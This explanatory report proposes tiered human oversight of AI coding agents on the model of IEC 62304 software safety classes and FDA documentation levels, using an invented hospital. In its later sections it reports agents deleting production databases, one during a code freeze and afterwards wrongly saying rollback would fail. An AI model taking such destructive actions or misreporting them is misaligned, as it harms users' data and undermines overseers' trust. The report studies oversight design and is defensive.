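# Tiered Oversight of AI Coding Agents Modeled on Medical Software Safety Classes

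## What are medical software safety classes, and why consider them for coding agents?

Medical software safety classes are labels that manufacturers give to the software in a medical device according to the worst harm its failure could cause. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining such software, has three classes, A, B and C. The higher the class, the more manufacturers must document, test and review. Tiered oversight of AI coding agents would borrow this idea to decide how closely people should watch an AI system that writes and changes code.

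A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out software work itself. It edits files, runs commands and sometimes deploys the new code to live use. Earlier tools offered snippets for a programmer to accept or fix. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that also configure their own working environment, run the program, diagnose what went wrong and try again. In "vibe coding", developers judge code by what it does when it runs and do not inspect it line by line. That may be fine for a hobby project but is more questionable for a drug pump, and one organisation may well have code of both kinds.

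### More code than people can read

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code entering the codebase at Anthropic, the company that makes it, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code measure quantity and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. For oversight, though, quantity is close to the right measure, because someone has to read those lines or decide not to. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

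The tasks are getting longer too. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The Rundown AI also notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may simply have become better at choosing what to delegate.

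Those numbers also mean that agents working alone still fail at more than half of such tasks, and the failures are unevenly spread. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model. An earlier report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, found a similar weakness on its own benchmark of production-quality code, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), where the best model scored 45.5%. The score is not a pass rate but a weighted total of many criteria, with zero for any solution that misses an essential one. Cognition's diagnosis, which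 is probably more useful than the score, is that models struggle to respect unwritten constraints and to foresee the long-term consequences of a change. A test suite is unlikely to catch either problem, since people write tests for the constraints they remembered to state.

Busy coding agents can produce more code than people have time to review. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) argues that neither reviewing everything nor reviewing nothing solves this problem. If people review everything at the old speed, they use up the time the agents saved. Kang cites the software company Atlassian, where the amount of human feedback needed limited the value of agents that worked under constant supervision. If people review nothing, code that affects important functions goes live with no evidence of human oversight. Kang writes mainly about banks and other regulated firms, and so treats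 this second failure chiefly as a breach of the rules. In a hospital, the first person affected by a mistake in unreviewed code may be a patient.

### One agent, three systems

Take an invented hospital with its own software team and a single coding agent. The agent maintains the software in the infusion pumps, which push drugs into patients' veins at a set rate. It also maintains the staff rota and the public website. (Real hospitals mostly buy their pumps with the software already inside, so the case is a little artificial, but it puts very unequal stakes in front of one agent.)

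Suppose a coding agent makes two ten-line changes. One adjusts the spacing on the visiting-hours page, and the other tidies the function that converts a prescribed dose into a pumping rate. The two look much alike in a list of finished work because they have the same author and length, and both passed all their tests.

Safety engineers use three terms to separate a software fault from the injury it can lead to. *Harm* is the injury or damage, here a patient who stops breathing after too much morphine. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as morphine flowing too fast. A *hazardous situation* exposes people or property to a hazard, for instance when a nurse connects a patient to a pump whose conversion function is wrong. The faulty line of code is none of these by itself, because it hurts nobody until someone installs it and starts an infusion.

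*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. A conversion bug that shows up once in a million infusions has the same severity as one that shows up every time, since either could kill a patient. A spacing error on the visiting-hours page has almost no severity. The rota is harder to classify because a bug there might only double-book a porter, which is a nuisance, or it might leave intensive care one nurse short overnight, which could be much worse.

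*Verification* means checking, with recorded evidence, that software meets its stated requirements. If the pump must stop when it detects air in the line, verification means feeding air into the line and recording what the pump does. It does not establish whether the requirement was the right one. *Change control* is the process by which people request, assess, approve, make, check and record a change. It has its own clause in IEC's *Health software* (2021), a draft revision of IEC 62304. In a traditional team, several people carry out these steps over days or weeks. A coding agent can propose a change, make it, test it and write the record in a few minutes, and unless someone has arranged otherwise, nobody else may review it.

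### The medical idea

The medical approach ranks software by the worst harm its failure could cause, and requires more work to build and check software in higher classes. According to MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?*, class A is for software whose failure cannot injure anyone, class B for software that could cause a non-serious injury, and class C for software that could cause death or serious injury. The ranking also takes account of safeguards outside the software, as MathWorks explains, so a mechanical limiter on a pump's flow could affect the class of the pump's software. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, lacked the hardware interlocks of earlier models.

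This software safety class determines how rigorously a manufacturer must develop the software. It is easy to confuse with the device risk class because both rise with danger, but the device risk class is a separate legal label for the whole product that determines its route to market and whether an outside body must assess it.

Of a hospital's pump software, rota and website, only the pump software strictly falls under IEC 62304, because the other two are not medical devices. Ranking all three on the same scale extends the standard's safety classes to software it doesn't cover.

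A hypothetical example shows how tiers can save review time. Suppose the agent produces forty changes a day and a careful reading takes fifteen minutes. Reading them all would take ten hours, which is more than one reviewer has. Four of the forty changes affect the pumps, twelve the rota and twenty-four the website. The team puts pump changes in a high tier of oversight and spends an hour on each. Rota changes go in a middle tier and get ten minutes each. Website changes go in a low tier, where automated tests run and nobody reads the code. Review now takes six hours in total, and each pump change gets an hour instead of fifteen minutes.

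The saving depends on sorting each change into the right tier. If the agent edits a shared date-handling library as part of a website job, and the pump software uses the same library, a change that could affect a patient goes into the tier where no one reads the changes. Medical manufacturers face the same danger, but their changes are made by people and come more slowly. With an agent, one wrong label could let dozens of changes through before anyone notices.

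Kang points to precedents for graded schemes outside medicine, in aviation and nuclear power, and relies particularly on the levels of driving automation. The driving levels are a weaker model for this purpose than they first appear, because they rank how much of the driving the system does without considering how bad a crash would be. A medical safety class ranks the consequences of a failure, regardless of who or what did the work. This is a large part of its appeal for machine-written code, because a team can see that a dosing function deserves more care than a web page without a theory of how trustworthy the agent is. It may also be a weakness if the agent's freedom of action is itself a source of danger.

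### Where the idea stands

Software in a medical device must meet the device rules regardless of who or what wrote it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both software that is a medical product on its own and software built into hardware such as a pump. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* defines the standalone kind by its medical purpose, not by who wrote it. Innolitics, a consultancy, concludes in *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026) that AI-written code must satisfy IEC 62304 and the companion standards on risk management and quality systems like any other code. In its view, compliance depends on the evidence around the code, so human-written code isn't compliant on its own either.

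Innolitics makes money by getting devices through FDA review, so it has a financial interest in concluding that agent-written code can pass with help. It acknowledges that many regulatory consultants disagree and consider such code too opaque, and too hard to trace back to requirements, ever to pass. Both sides accept that the standards apply, but they disagree about whether a manufacturer can gather honest evidence about what Innolitics calls "Dark Code", which is code that no human has read. The disagreement seems smaller than it sounds, because Innolitics' own method includes careful review and repair of the prototype, a hazard analysis, a protective layer of new code around the original and a full set of tests.

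In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to the law firm Katten, it covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. That definition would seem to exclude an agent that writes pump code but leaves no model inside the pump. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the paper as a request for comment, not draft or final guidance, with 26 questions, some of them on agentic AI. The law firm Covington (2026) describes two risk scales in the paper, one for how strongly the software directs its user or acts by itself and the other for the consequences of relying on a wrong output, whereas IEC 62304 ranks only by consequence.

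Outside medicine, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It covers security, identity and the ability of agents to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by June the listening sessions were over and drafts of security controls were on the way. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the initiative may be a precursor to frameworks that shape procurement and supervision. In October, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for occasions when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. The practices are mainly for organisations that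 train or evaluate highly capable agents. They are arranged by the stage of an incident, from preparation to reporting, and do not sort an agent's work by the harm it could do.

As of early December 2026, no US regulator or standards body appears to have adopted severity classes for coding agents in general. It is less clear whether any elsewhere have done so. Kang compared financial and AI rules from Thailand, Singapore and the European Union, among others, and concluded that they call for proportionate oversight without specifying how to apply it to development work. Kang claims to fill that gap with a three-tier framework, so a survey by someone with less at stake would be welcome. The framework assigns tiers by regulatory impact, closeness to customers, reversibility and data sensitivity, but not by bodily injury. A team that wanted a medical-style scheme for its agents would have to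 build much of it itself.

An oversight scheme modeled on these classes would also be based on a standard under revision. The second edition of IEC 62304 was still a draft in October 2026. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the new edition would replace the three classes with two levels of rigour, with B and C merged into the upper level. According to the Johner Institute, some in Germany are already discussing how manufacturers could restore the distinction between B and C within that level.

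## How do the medical schemes set a class, and what does each class require?

Under clause 4.3 of IEC 62304, which the IEC rewrote in 2015, a manufacturer sets the class of its software by answering three questions. Can a software failure contribute to a hazardous situation? If so, is the risk acceptable after accounting for safeguards outside the software? If it isn't, how badly could someone be hurt? The FDA's separate scheme uses a different rule, and a safeguard that lowers a pump's class under IEC 62304 can leave its FDA level unchanged.

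### Working down from class C

LDRA's *Ease the Heartache of Medical Device Software Certification*, a briefing from a company that sells software-testing tools, reproduces the 2015 rule as a decision tree. The tree starts at class C, so manufacturers have to justify a lower class. Unclassified software stays in class C, according to the Johner Institute, which trains and advises device manufacturers. A company can also skip classification and do all the work required for class C.

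The first test for a lower class is whether a software failure could give rise to a hazardous situation. If it couldn't, the software is class A. In an infusion pump, the code that sets the flow rate plainly isn't class A, but the routine that draws the manufacturer's logo at startup might be, as long as a crash in it can't stop anything else.

If a hazardous situation is possible, the manufacturer looks at external risk controls, which are safeguards outside the software, though possibly inside the product, that prevent or limit harm when the software fails. The Johner Institute lists a machine shaped so its moving part can't trap a finger, a motor whose physical limits cap its speed, and a second software system, on its own hardware, that checks the first and steps in when something is wrong. A person who checks the values before anyone acts on them can count too. The manufacturer has to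 verify that each safeguard exists and works, which for a human check usually means usability tests. A monitoring routine inside the same software system may well make the device safer, but it can't lower the class.

If the risk is acceptable with those safeguards in place, the software is class A. Otherwise, it is class B if the worst injury would be non-serious and class C if it could be serious or fatal.

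Software can therefore be class A either because it is harmless or because external safeguards adequately limit its risk. The usual one-line definition, that class A software cannot injure anyone, covers only the first case. A pump controller that would be lethal without its mechanical limiter could in principle also be class A.

The 2015 rule made it easier to lower the class of software. Before then, as LDRA explains, the class depended on severity alone, and a hardware safeguard could lower software from C to B or from B to A. Now a sufficiently effective safeguard lowers it directly from C to A. The IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) describes the change in its introduction as a clarification and "a risk-based approach". One of the experts drafting the next edition calls it "softening" in slides on Qualio's website, which seems more candid.

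### Why the software counts as certain to fail

When setting the class, the manufacturer must assume that the probability of a software failure is 1. The Johner Institute quotes a reason from the 2006 edition: there was no agreement on how to determine the probability of software failures by traditional statistical methods.

The assumption covers the failure of the software and nothing after it. The Johner Institute traces a chain in which software displays the wrong medicine, someone takes it without noticing the error, and the patient reacts badly. Put as a formula, with each step conditional on the one before:

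P(harm) = P(software fails) × P(failure exposes the patient) × P(exposure injures the patient)

Even with the first factor set to 1, external risk controls can reduce the other two. In an invented example, a pump's mechanical limiter fails in one infusion in a million, and half of all patients exposed to a runaway flow of morphine would die. If the software is certain to fail, the chance of death per infusion is one in two without the limiter and one in two million with it. A manufacturer whose limit is one death per million infusions would accept the risk only with the limiter.

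Outside classification, manufacturers may use realistic probabilities of software failure. The 2006 wording was easy to misread on this point, and some auditors still insist that failure is certain. That reading would make the risk of almost any standalone program that displays drug doses unacceptable. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the standard's working group, told the Johner Institute that the assumption was for safety classification only, and the 2015 text makes that explicit. For ordinary risk estimates, the institute suggests at most one failure in a hundred uses for new software developed following the prescribed process and tested almost completely, and a figure at least ten times lower for software already proven in use. These are a consultancy's rules of thumb, and it concedes that the true values are very hard to estimate.

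The Johner Institute also objects that the decision tree reserves classes B and C for software that leaves an unacceptable risk, yet manufacturers generally can't sell products with unacceptable risks. Taken literally, the rule would allow only class A software on the market. The wording is poor, but the rule makes sense if there are two separate risk calculations. To set the class, the manufacturer assumes the software will fail and counts only external safeguards. To decide whether to sell the product, the manufacturer can use a realistic failure rate and also count alarms and checks inside the software. A pump's risk can therefore be unacceptable in the first calculation and acceptable in the second.

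### What each class requires

The class determines which of the standard's clauses a manufacturer has to follow. The table combines the accounts of LDRA and the Johner Institute.

| Work | What it involves | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements (5.2) | Record what the software must do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture (5.3) | Define the main parts and how they connect | No | Yes | Yes |
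| Detailed design (5.4) | Specify each unit closely enough to code it correctly | No | No | Yes |
| Unit testing (5.5) | Check each of the smallest parts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integration testing (5.6) | Check that the parts work together | No | Yes | Yes |
| System testing (5.7) | Check the finished software against its requirements | Yes, since 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Release (5.8) | Document the version that goes out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
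| Maintenance (6) | Assess, make and retest later changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Summaries of the standard disagree on several of these rows. They are most likely to be wrong about system testing for class A, because the 2006 edition did not require it and older summaries still circulate. Even the Johner Institute's article first limits class A to requirements and release, then adds system tests two sentences later. It also lists unit testing among the duties of class B, but shortly afterward treats it as something a class B manufacturer might hope to skip. LDRA describes the same maintenance process for all software, without dividing it by class.

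The standard assigns classes to individual subclauses, so this table of whole clauses is a simplification. For instance, LDRA points out that subclause 5.4.2, which requires a design detailed enough for programmers to implement each unit correctly, applies only to class C. The standard has its own summary by class, Table A.1, but in February 2026 the German standards body, DIN, began a corrigendum, *Medical device software*, to correct an entry in that table in the 2016 German edition. A manufacturer classifying software should rely on the subclauses themselves.

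The largest step in this table is from A to B, which adds architecture, unit testing and integration testing. Class C adds mainly detailed design. MedDeviceGuide, a website for device manufacturers, describes a compliance cliff between B and C, but it is hard to see one in the table. The Johner Institute considers most arguments over B or C pointless, since no professional team would do without detailed design or unit tests. It advises manufacturers to develop everything to the level of class C, and calls the standard "the lower limit of non-professionalism". LDRA observes that companies verify and test all their software whatever its class, though in varying depth. Both firms sell help with this work, so they have some reason to recommend more of it. If they are right about normal practice, the classes change the written record more than the engineering, and it remains an open question whether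 a fuller record makes the software safer.

### Splitting software into parts

A manufacturer can give parts of a program different classes if the parts are segregated, meaning separated so that a fault in one doesn't affect another. The IEC calls the whole program a software system, the smallest parts units, and anything from the whole down to a unit an item. The manufacturer decides how finely to divide the program.

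LDRA describes the standard's own example, a class C system containing item X, which has little to do with safety, and item Y, which is critical. If X can't negatively affect Y, X may carry a lower class. The manufacturer can then split Y, and then its parts, in the same way. The standard permits any mechanism that achieves the separation.

The manufacturer has to show that the separation between components is effective. The Johner Institute recommends arguing from how loosely the components are connected. A component that never calls another is more loosely connected to it than one that calls its functions or handles its errors. Running the two on different hardware is a particularly strong argument, although the manufacturer could then treat them as two separate systems.

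The whole system keeps the highest class among its parts, however it is divided. A pump with a small class C dosing routine and a large class A help menu is a class C system. The help menu may need less work, but only while it stays separate from the dosing routine. Any library that both parts use has to meet class C. A programmer can undo the separation years later by adding one call between the two parts.

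Segregation also has drawbacks. According to the Johner Institute, developers find it difficult to follow different rules in different parts of one system, and discussions about classes sometimes take more time than they save.

### The FDA's Basic and Enhanced levels

When the FDA reviews an application to sell a device, it uses two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced, rather than the letters A, B and C. FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends Enhanced documentation when a failure or flaw in any of the device's software functions could put a patient, a user or anyone else nearby in a hazardous situation where death or serious injury is a "probable risk". It recommends Basic documentation for every other device with software. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

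In that rule, a serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. "Probable" excludes purely hypothetical risks. The manufacturer must consider foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse, and the likelihood that poor cybersecurity could compromise the device.

The main difference from IEC 62304 is that the FDA wants manufacturers to judge the risk before they put any risk control in place, whereas clause 4.3 of the IEC standard takes external controls into account first. A mechanical limiter therefore doesn't change the FDA level, however well it works.

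One of the guidance's 27 examples is an infrared forehead thermometer for use at home or in a clinic. The FDA believes a software failure would not, in general, present a probable risk of death or serious injury, so the thermometer is classified as Basic. A falsely normal reading could still delay treatment for a sick child, but "in general" presumably allows for such cases. A hospital ventilator is classified as Enhanced because a failure to deliver breaths at the right time could kill the patient.

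Another of the FDA's examples shows that a device's risk class does not by itself determine its documentation level. An implanted sensor that measures pressure in the artery to the lungs is in class III, the highest US device risk class, for which the FDA generally recommends Enhanced documentation. The FDA accepts Basic documentation for this sensor because the danger of death or serious injury comes from the implant and the procedure, not the software. The manufacturer of such a device has to explain in detail why Basic is enough.

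A device's circumstances of use can be hard to distinguish from its safeguards. The FDA assigns the Basic level to a test that screens for human papillomavirus, partly because doctors have other tests available and should use the result together with the patient's history and an examination. An engineer could reasonably call the doctor's review a risk control, but the FDA seems to treat it as part of the intended use, which does count in setting the level. A manufacturer could therefore obtain a lower level by describing a product as an aid to someone else's decision, but not by adding a mechanical stop.

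The documentation level determines what manufacturers send to the FDA. Of the ten kinds of document in the guidance, seven are the same at both levels, including the software requirements, the risk management file and the list of known defects that the manufacturer has left unfixed. The other three are:

- **Design specification.** At Enhanced, the manufacturer submits the technical design of the software. At Basic, it keeps the design in its own files.
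- **Development and maintenance practices.** Basic requires a summary, and Enhanced adds the complete plans for maintenance and for managing versions. A declaration of conformity to the relevant parts of IEC 62304 will do instead at either level.
- **Testing.** Both levels include a full protocol and report for tests of the whole system. Enhanced adds the protocols and reports for unit and integration tests, which Basic only summarises.

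A company with a Basic device still has to write the design specification, and the FDA can ask for it during review. The agency also expects the design to come before the code. It warns that design records written long after development could raise doubts about whether the company controls its design process. A coding agent can produce a plausible specification from finished code in minutes, so a complete set of documents is now weaker evidence that the design came first.

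The two levels replaced a 2005 scale of minor, moderate and major "levels of concern". FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), the transcript of a webinar for industry, explains how the scales relate. Under the old rules a manufacturer answered a series of questions, and some answers were enough to determine the level, so software intended for use with a drug, for example, was automatically of major concern. Devices of moderate concern will now in many cases be Basic, and those of major concern will be Enhanced.

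At the same webinar, an engineer from the device company Stryker asked whether class B meant Basic and class C meant Enhanced. Aneesh Deoras of the FDA replied that the agency had compared the two schemes line by line. For development practices, A and B largely correspond to Basic and C to Enhanced, but the schemes don't match in other areas, and Deoras recommended a separate assessment under the FDA's own rule.

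One reason is that the FDA sets the level for the device as a whole. The Johner Institute's article says that manufacturers may set a level for each function, but the guidance recommends the Enhanced level when any function meets the test. The FDA's levels also have no counterpart to segregation, which can exempt part of a program from class C requirements.

### One pump under both schemes

The two schemes can diverge widely on an infusion pump with a mechanical flow limiter. The limiter can be as simple as a narrow tube, which a software error cannot widen. The FDA's definition of an infusion pump includes designs in which such a tube determines the flow rate.

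Suppose first that the pump has no limiter. Its software converts the prescribed dose into a motor speed, and a bug could make the motor run far too fast. Nothing outside the software would stop this hazardous situation, and the patient could die of an overdose, so the software is class C. Its FDA level is Enhanced, as in the FDA's example of a hospital infusion pump.

With the limiter in place, the class depends on the harm the limited flow could still cause. Clinicians might judge that the fastest possible flow would make a patient ill for some hours but cause no serious injury. If that risk is still unacceptable, the software is class B. If the tube is narrow enough to make the risk acceptable, the software may be class A.

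A limiter does not, however, protect a patient who receives too little. In its example, the FDA lists two pump failures, delivering at the wrong rate and not delivering at all. Some patients need a continuous infusion to maintain their blood pressure, and for them a pump that stops can be as dangerous as one that delivers too fast. Unless another external control covers that failure, the software stays in class C.

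| Invented pump | Worst harm that remains | IEC class | FDA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limiter | Death from overdose | C | Enhanced |
| Limiter; limited flow can cause brief illness; a stoppage does no harm | Non-serious injury | B | Enhanced |
| Limiter; risks from limited flow and from a stoppage are both acceptable | None that makes the risk unacceptable | A | Enhanced |
| Limiter; a stoppage could kill | Death from loss of the drug | C | Enhanced |

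Whether a pump can qualify for the lower class this way also depends on which patients it serves. The pump in the FDA's example serves adults, children and newborns. A tube narrow enough to protect a newborn from any overdose would be too slow for an adult who needs fluid quickly, so a general-purpose pump probably can't qualify this way. A pump for one drug and one group of patients has a better chance.

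The FDA column never changes because the FDA sets the level before considering risk controls, and the limiter is a risk control. A cover note to the FDA's guidance on infusion pumps confirms that they were of major concern under the old scale and should now generally be Enhanced, though the level may vary with the specifics of a device. A pump for fluids that are harmless at any speed might be an exception, since the difference would lie in its intended use rather than in a safeguard.

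A lower IEC class may save little work for a manufacturer that sells in the United States. A class A pump controller needs no detailed design or unit tests under IEC 62304, but at the FDA's Enhanced level its manufacturer has to submit a design specification and reports of unit and integration tests. The Johner Institute lists as one risk of aiming for a low class that the documents may fall short of what other markets require.

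Giving credit for external controls rewards companies for building them, and a limiter that cannot fail in the same way as the software is probably worth more than another review of the code. But the class then depends on the company's own judgment that the limiter works, and it can become wrong if someone later replaces the tube. The FDA's rule is harder to dispute, and the class it sets stays valid after such a change, but it treats a well-guarded pump like an unguarded one. A team that assigns tiers to a coding agent's changes would also have to decide whether to give credit for its own safeguards, such as automatic rollback.

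### The draft second edition

The planned merger of classes B and C in the second edition may change less than it appears to, because the two classes differ little now. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) calls the merged level Level II. If Level II keeps the requirements of class C, manufacturers of class B software will mainly have to add detailed design.

The scope would change more, because the new edition would apply to health software in general, including medical device software, according to the project page for BSI's *Medical device software*. An earlier draft, quoted by the Johner Institute, defined health software to include programs made specifically for managing people's health or for "the delivery of care". A hospital's staff rota might fall under that definition, but its visiting-hours page would not. NSF adds that the meaning of harm would expand to include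 damage to property and the environment, in line with the risk management standard ISO 14971. Both changes would bring the standard closer to the mix of software that a coding agent is likely to work on.

The idea of two levels goes back at least to an earlier IEC draft, whose contents page lists a clause on "software process rigor level". That attempt failed because the parties could not reach consensus, according to Jama Software's summary of a webinar on the revision, and the record of the European version ends with a decision to drop the project. A design specification survived, and the present working group uses it as a guide, though not every national committee is happy with it.

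Sources conflict on when the new edition will appear. Critical Software, an engineering company, announced on one page that the edition would arrive on 12 August 2026, but on another page it gave early to mid 2027 as the IEC's official forecast and described the text as stable. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the working group had had to deal with almost 1,500 comments on the 2025 committee draft and was about to issue a second one. The institute did not expect a final draft before 2028, so publication might slip to 2029. It cited October 2028 as the IEC's forecast.

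The later dates are much more credible. IntuitionLabs reported that the revision was at the committee-draft stage in mid-2026. It also cited a July report in which VDE, the German electrical engineering association, expected the next committee draft in August, the month in which Critical Software had said the revision would be published. A copy of the IEC's project record on the website of Serbia's standards body shows a committee draft dated 29 May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Critical Software's claim that the final-draft phase had begun that month. The expert whose slides appear on Qualio's website also guessed 2028, with a question mark.

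Some of the confusion may come from the "stability date" of 2026 that the IEC's online store gives for the 2006 edition. This is the date until which the IEC will leave the text unchanged, as the 2015 amendment explains, and not a publication date. The IEC may then confirm the text for a further period, amend it, replace it or withdraw it.

The draft also contains guidance on AI, but IntuitionLabs reports that in the July 2026 working draft this guidance is in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. NSF describes it as planning for devices that incorporate AI, which is different from using an agent to write ordinary code for a device.

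The revision's plan for varying rigor from project to project may be a more useful part of it for overseeing agents. According to the Johner Institute, the design specification calls for methods in proportion to the product's intended use and risk. For example, design review could range from pair programming, where two people work on the same code together, to a formal review. Members of the German committee want manufacturers to set out their choices in the software development plan, where the old distinction between classes B and C might return.

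## Should a tier attach to the agent, the code it changes or the actions it can take?

A hospital that wants tiered oversight could assign a tier to the coding agent as a whole, to the code each change affects, or to each command the agent runs. Each option misses some ways the agent could do harm. The most workable unit is probably the session, meaning one run of the agent with one set of access rights. A session's tier should be at least as high as that of the most hazardous item the agent can alter with those rights. This rule adapts the segregation rule in IEC 62304, and no regulator appears to require it for agents.

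### One label for the agent

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, attach the tier to the agent. An organisation scores its agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the number of systems it can enter and how easily people can undo its actions. A score of 3 on any dimension, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the high tier (Tier 3 in ARC). An agent whose highest score is 2 goes in the middle tier. The formula also uses the average score, but the average never changes the result, because no agent can average 1.5 without scoring at least 2 on some dimension.

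Few agents can end up in the low tier (Tier 1 in ARC) under these rules. Liu and colleagues expect an autocomplete tool, which only suggests code, to be in that tier, but their worked example puts one in the middle tier because it remembers the current session and can see internal source code. They expect any coding assistant connected to production, the live systems that people use, to be in the high tier.

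The hospital's agent maintains the pumps, the rota and the website, so labelling it by its riskiest work would put all its changes in the high tier, including spacing fixes on the visiting-hours page. If each of its forty daily changes got the hour of review that pump changes need, the team would spend forty hours a day on review instead of six. Labelling the agent by its typical work would be worse. Most of its changes are to the website, so it would be in the low tier and nobody would read its changes to the dosing code. Liu and colleagues recommend assessing specific deployments and reassessing whenever an agent's tools or access change. That is sensible, but the label would then describe the agent's access more than the agent itself.

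An experiment with databases suggests that the choice of agent explains only part of the damage. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested small open-weight models on routine tasks with hidden hazards, such as clearing out test data stored beside live data. With default settings, the share of trials that permanently destroyed protected data ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model, and from zero to 15% depending on the database software. Apache Cassandra had no permanent losses because by default it saves a snapshot before emptying or deleting a table.

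These figures probably overstate the harm, since in more than half of the trials with a loss, only a backup copy disappeared. The models were also far smaller than those behind commercial coding agents. But the figures show the same model causing lasting damage on one system and none on another, and a label on the agent can't capture that difference.

### One label for the code

Kang's framework labels each code-generation task, mainly by what the resulting code will affect. This suits the hospital better, because the dosing function can be in the high tier and the visiting-hours page in the low one.

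Attaching the tier to the code works if harm comes from finished, installed software. But a coding agent also runs commands that take effect immediately. In Kang's middle tier, the agent writes and tests code on its own and a person approves the deployment, but the agent may delete a database table before then. Kang lists sandboxed execution, which confines the agent to an isolated environment, among the controls for every tier, so the framework guards against such harm to the extent that the sandbox contains the agent.

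In the best-known example of harm from a command, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted an application's production database during a declared code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building the application with the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he was able to recover the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) also treats the missing separation as the decisive issue, because the agent could reach live data from a development task regardless of its instructions.

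A case from February 2026 is better documented, because the engineer responsible published a timeline. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a small website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records everything it manages in a "state file". The loss took five steps:

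1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the website to the Terraform setup that already ran an online course platform. The agent advised keeping them separate.
2. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no record of the existing infrastructure, Terraform began to create duplicates.
3. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.
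4. During the cleanup, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it run.

The command deleted the platform's network, servers, database and automatic snapshots. The database held two and a half years of students' work, with 1,943,200 rows in a single table. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

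No faulty code had reached anyone. The task was to move a website, and a tier based on the website's code would have been low. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The shared setup seems at least as important, because the same mistake would probably have destroyed only the website if it had been set up separately.

### One label for each action

If a tier instead attaches to each command according to the harm it could do, a person approving a high-tier command can still miss the danger. "Destroy" would be near the top of any such list, and a team could require a person to approve it. But Grigorev saw the agent's reason for using the command and accepted it. The reason was sound as long as the state file listed only the duplicates. The agent had replaced that file some minutes earlier, in a step that looked like ordinary unpacking, and an approver would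 have needed to know this to spot the danger.

The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on what came before it. Kaya and colleagues found many cases of this on Valkey, a database server that can hold several numbered databases. One of its commands empties whichever database the connection is using. In 23 of the 57 Valkey trials with a loss, agents meant to clear the test data but emptied the live data, because every connection starts in database 0 and the researchers had put the live data there. A label on the command alone would be the same whether it emptied the test data or the live data.

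Labeling actions can still catch many mistakes. Kaya and colleagues also used a script, with no AI model involved, to test 22 standard mistakes against a list of forbidden command patterns and against restricted database permissions. The list did as well as the permissions in five of nine classes of mistake, better in three and worse in one. This somewhat overstates how well the list works, because the researchers wrote it alongside the mistakes it was supposed to catch. The list makes sense as a second barrier, but a team can't forbid every command that would be dangerous in some circumstances without also forbidding most database work.

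A team could instead label whole sequences of actions, but it would usually learn a sequence's combined effect only after the last step. Before the first step, the team can already know what the agent could alter. In Grigorev's case, the agent became able to alter the course platform when the website was added to the platform's Terraform setup, before anything had gone wrong.

### How regulated industries treat tools

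Manufacturers of medical devices, aircraft and cars already use software tools to make their products, and the rules for those tools differ from the rules for the products. None of these rules was written for autonomous coding agents, but they help show when a tool needs its own scrutiny.

FDA's guidance *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) covers software that manufacturers use to make medical devices or to run their quality management system, the set of procedures and records that keeps products to specification. It explicitly excludes verification and validation of the device software itself, so a manufacturer can't use it to decide how to check an agent's pump code. A manufacturer could use it for an agent that maintains the factory's inspection software, and the FDA lists AI tools among those the approach can cover.

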